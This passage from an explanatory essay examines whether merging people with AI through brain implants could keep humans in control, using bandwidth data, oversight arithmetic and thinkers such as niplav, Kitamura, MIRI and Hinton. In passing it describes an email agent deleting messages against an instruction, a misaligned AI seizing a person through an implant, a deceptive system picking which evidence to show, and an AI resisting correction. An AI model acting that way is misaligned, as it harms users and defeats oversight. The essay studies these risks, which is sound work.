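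| Activity | Reported rate | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people in a 2017 implant study | – | 1.4 to 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Fastest typing in Brown's trial | 22 words a minute | About 1.8 | Brown University |
| Fastest typing with a Neuralink implant | 40 words a minute | About 3.3 | Tesla Mag |
| Able-bodied people using a mouse | – | 8 to 10 | Tesla Mag |
| Human behaviour across many tasks | – | About 10 | Jiang |

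The methods differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. On 1 October 2026 Neuralink claimed a new record for cursor control, 11.32 bits per second. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), it also aims to help people communicate at 140 words a minute. That rate, about 12 bits per second, would give people back the speed of ordinary conversation but not take them far beyond it.

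Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant. The company describes this figure as a benchmark of how much information the device collects, so it does not show that a person can make decisions at that rate.

Jiang bases his argument on other people's measurements. He accepts that people may form plans faster than their bodies can carry them out, and that nobody knows how fast. The ten-bit figure is therefore good evidence about what people do now, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit.

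Software can also save the user effort by guessing what she wants to say. If she accepts a complete sentence it offers, she has produced a long message with one small choice. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a speech decoder, built with the help of language models, that reduced word errors from about 25% to 10%. Language models help because they predict which words are likely to come next. This suits routine requests, such as ordering lunch, but someone who wants to overrule an AI may need to say something unlikely, and a decoder that favors likely sentences could get that instruction wrong.

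Faster input faces a similar limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss merging in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* points out that screens already carry information from the internet to the brain. Besides delivering data, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with the person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists do not yet know how the brain stores either.

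### One person and 30,000 agents

Suppose an AI agent writes 3,000 words a minute and a person reads 250. Twelve people would have to read without a break to follow its work. A company with 30,000 agents would need 360,000 readers. If an interface let everyone read and understand ten times faster, the company would still need 36,000.

It could ask for summaries. If each summary is a hundredth as long as the original, 3,600 ordinary readers would be enough, or 360 with the interface. In this example, summaries reduce the number of readers needed by ten times as large a factor as the interface does. But an AI would have to write the summaries, and the readers would depend on what it included. Summer Yue's email agent began deleting messages after a summary left out her instruction to wait.

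Supporters could reply that nobody in charge of a large organisation reads everything. Ball imagines each person as the chief executive of a vast company of AI workers, deciding which goals the company pursues. A person can say "stop" or "sell the factory" in a second, so a bandwidth of ten bits per second doesn't alone prevent people from setting goals.

Finding out whether the workers pursue those goals is harder. A chief executive has auditors, rivals and employees who might report wrongdoing, and most of them think at about the same speed as she does. If AI systems do the auditing too, she needs a reason to trust at least some of them. A faster interface lets her check more samples of their work, but she still needs another way to decide which samples to check.

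### Whether the human part would still set the goals

Altman's own examples are evidence against the fifth premise, because in each one the technology influenced the person's goals. He thought the merger had already begun because phones directed what people did, social media feeds determined how they felt, and he found it very hard to resist the algorithms' influence.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav describes how competition could push people out of combined human-AI systems. While the AI is weaker than the person, it limits what the two can do together. Once the AI is stronger, the person becomes the limit, and companies that use AI alone may outcompete those that keep people involved.

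Suppose an AI takes one second to prepare each step of a task, and a person then takes 30 seconds to approve it. An interface cuts the approval time to three seconds, and later the AI becomes ten times faster. The table shows how many steps they complete per hour at each stage.

| Arrangement | AI needs 1 second | AI needs 0.1 second |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| With approval in 30 seconds | 116 | 120 |
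| With approval in 3 seconds | 900 | 1,161 |

Without the interface, AI alone is at first 31 times as fast as the pair. The interface reduces this to four times, but when the AI speeds up, AI alone is again 31 times as fast. This illustrates niplav's main objection, that an interface gives people a one-time gain while AI keeps improving. If AI doubled its speed every year, it would cancel a tenfold gain in about three years and four months.

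People could approve only the important steps, and a law could require every company to keep them involved. Both measures would help just as much if people used a keyboard instead of merging with AI, so they are reasons for good rules about delegation and do little to support merging.

Speed would not matter if the AI part shared the person's goals. Otherwise, merging moves the control problem inside the person, who still has to notice that the AI is pursuing something else and stop it, but may now depend on the AI to think the matter through. niplav adds that a misaligned AI would have a reason to remove the person's influence, since she could interfere with its goals. Merging would therefore be safe only with an AI that was already aligned or that did not single-mindedly pursue a goal.

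Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to express the limit mathematically. Let H be the brain's capacity to process information, and F the flow of information between brain and machine. The amount of decision-making a person can validly consent to is g(H, F), which increases with both. Everything in that flow has to pass through the brain, so F cannot exceed H, and that amount can never exceed g(H, H), however powerful the machine becomes.

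This result depends on Kitamura's assumption that the brain must do whatever processing makes consent valid. Someone who thinks the machine has become part of the person would reject that assumption. The model also doesn't show how high the limit is, and a person can validly consent to a broad plan without examining every step. But it does show that supporters of merging have to decide whether the machine's decisions count as human. If they don't, the machine's growing power does not increase human control. If they do, the merged agent stays in control by definition, even when the brain contributes almost nothing.

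### Manipulation and ownership

Implants that write to the brain would give an AI new ways to influence people. niplav warns that a misaligned AI could take over a person this way and use her to start more copies of itself. Brains did not evolve to resist signals sent directly to their neurons, whereas people have long experience of resisting lies and flattery. A read-only device would avoid this danger, although the AI could still learn a lot about the user. Two-way interfaces were at the research stage when Erler and Müller wrote.

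The kind of merger Musk hopes for would make such manipulation hard to notice. According to the writer Tim Urban, whom niplav quotes, Musk hopes that AI will become an extra layer of the mind that feels like part of oneself. When the AI solved a problem, the user would feel that she had solved it. But if the AI gave her a new desire, that might also feel like her own, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot can at least remember where it came from.

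Even a device that only reads brain activity has to interpret what its user wants. Participants in Neuralink's speech trial used to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding of their speech. CHIP reports that the company has now tested software that recognises from brain activity when the user wants to speak. This helps people who are losing the use of their muscles, but in an interface that controls powerful agents, the same software would remove a deliberate act that confirmed the user's intention.

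Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the company, and that outsiders could hijack an interface. They also ask whether a user would be responsible for a harmful command that came from an automatic thought she could barely control.

Shared software would spread such problems. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a decoding model from one participant to another while keeping 99% of its weights unchanged. This should make implants easier to set up, but a flaw in a shared model could affect everyone who uses it. Having several keyholders would also be less useful if their implants ran the same software, because one tampered update could reach all of them.

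People might not be free to refuse a merger with AI. Soldiers have to obey orders, and Erler and Müller think armies may press them to use implants. Erler and Müller consider this less likely for civilians in the near future, but employers could pressure staff to wear devices that need no surgery. In Hyperdimensional, Ball hopes people can opt out of a merger, but he worries most that they may not be able to.

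### Who would merge, and whether they would survive

Altman wants a single team in which everyone cares about everyone else. About a hundred people have taken part in implant trials so far, so any early merger would include only a tiny part of humanity. If the number of people with implants doubled every year, it would take nearly 17 years to reach ten million, or about one person in 800.

If merging works and the first thousand people to do it control very powerful AI, everyone else would depend on them. niplav worries that these people might become drunk with power or fail to cope with what they learned. Such a merger could prevent an AI takeover but still leave most people permanently without a say over the future.

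The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic doubt about whether a person would survive a deep merger. If someone gradually replaced their brain with AI components, the result might have the same memories and behaviour. But a copy could also have these while the original person was still alive, and the copy would be a different person. So having the same memories and behaviour does not prove that the original person has survived.

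This is no reason to worry about Arbaugh, whose brain is intact and who uses his implant to move a cursor. The doubt grows as more of a person's thinking moves to the machine, but so does the power that merging is supposed to provide. Kitamura proposes to avoid the limit on consent by adding lab-grown brain tissue, but assumes that the risk to a person's identity would grow with the amount of tissue. His model assigns no such risk to implants, but only because it treats added tissue as the only source of risk. A light merger may therefore preserve the person but leave her less capable than advanced AI. If a deeper merger did produce a match for AI, the result might no longer be the same person.

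### Replies from supporters

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that safety should come from shared regulation, in which person and AI correct each other, rather than from one side commanding the other. They conclude that trying to constrain AI as a separate object misses much of what can go wrong, because AI already influences what people notice, which options they consider and how they reason.

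In their account, people remain responsible for goals, values and judgement, while AI calculates and searches for patterns. The AI should show where its claims come from and how uncertain they are, let the user compare sources, and prompt her to check when the stakes are high. For example, if it recommends that the grocery wholesaler drop a supplier, it would show the manager the delivery records and an argument for keeping the supplier before asking her to decide.

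Such a design could reduce the slow loss of judgement that comes from accepting whatever an assistant suggests. Gutoreva and colleagues say that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that people who know little about AI could become more dependent than others. The design also requires the AI to do its part as agreed. A deceptive system could choose which records to show the manager, and she would need an independent check to find out. Shared regulation therefore works best alongside outside control and cannot replace it.

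niplav lists more modest ways in which interfaces could help. A person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and spot a dangerous plan sooner. People might take over the long-term planning that is most likely to go wrong, and leave short-term tasks to the AI. Data from implants might also help researchers understand what people value. niplav became somewhat more favourable to interfaces after collecting these arguments, but still thought other safety research more promising, partly because interfaces would speed up the people building more powerful AI as well.

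These uses do not require a merger. People would use the interface as a better tool for supervising AI, and it could help most while AI is still weak enough for people to understand.

### Whether merging could restore lost control

MIRI's supplement compares augmented humans to cyborg horses. In principle, engineers could one day put enough machinery in a horse for it to keep up with a racing car. But nobody could have done it in 1908, when the Model T appeared, even with a 20-year head start. Cars were much easier to build, just as building a more powerful AI is easier than making a human brain much more capable.

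The analogy illustrates the claim about timing but doesn't prove it. Current technology offers some support, since the best implants have only just reached the speed of a computer mouse, while thousands of AI agents are already at work. The order could change if governments stopped or greatly slowed AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. They also support making people more intelligent, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger.

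If people had already lost control, merging would be a poor way to get it back. Surgeons would need working hospitals, and companies would need factories and networks, some of which the authorities might have shut down to contain the AI. People would also be connecting their brains to computers without knowing which computers were safe. A rogue AI would have no reason to share its power with them. Merging with a different, friendly AI would help only if that AI could defeat the rogue one, and in that case people could use it without merging.

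When people lose control gradually, interfaces might help some of them understand complicated systems again. But an implant could make it harder for people to take a function back from AI. An official who relied on one to reason might struggle in the benefits office's monthly test without AI, and she might not know which of her abilities would remain with the implant off.

People would have to merge with AI before they lost control of it, and they would have to start with an AI they already had good reason to trust. Companies that could build such an AI would have solved most of the problem that merging is supposed to avoid.

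### Hinton's alternative

Geoffrey Hinton also doubts that people can dominate AI much more intelligent than they are. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should instead try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them. He said mothers and babies were the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it.

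A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its crying gets her out of bed, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and when to ignore it. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, people in the baby's position would not be in control, because they could not reliably pursue a goal that the AI considered bad for them. Hinton openly accepts that people would give up command, in the hope of keeping them safe. Merging is meant to keep people in command, but they would probably lose it as the AI part grew.

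His proposal avoids several of merging's problems. It requires no surgery, it could protect people who never use AI, and it doesn't depend on how fast anyone can read. But nobody knows how to give an AI lasting care for people, or how to confirm that an AI has it. The care would also have to survive retraining and pass to every copy and successor. A caring AI could still be hard to correct if it was wrongly confident that it knew what was good for people, like the confident robot in the off-switch game.

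Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what the AI cared about. If it cared only about health and comfort, people might live well but never again decide anything important. Good parents also want their children to make their own decisions, and they eventually step back. An AI that cared about people the same way might leave them a real say over their future and accept a decision to switch it off. Developers who followed Hinton's advice would need to test both whether a system is kind and whether it respects choices it considers mistaken.
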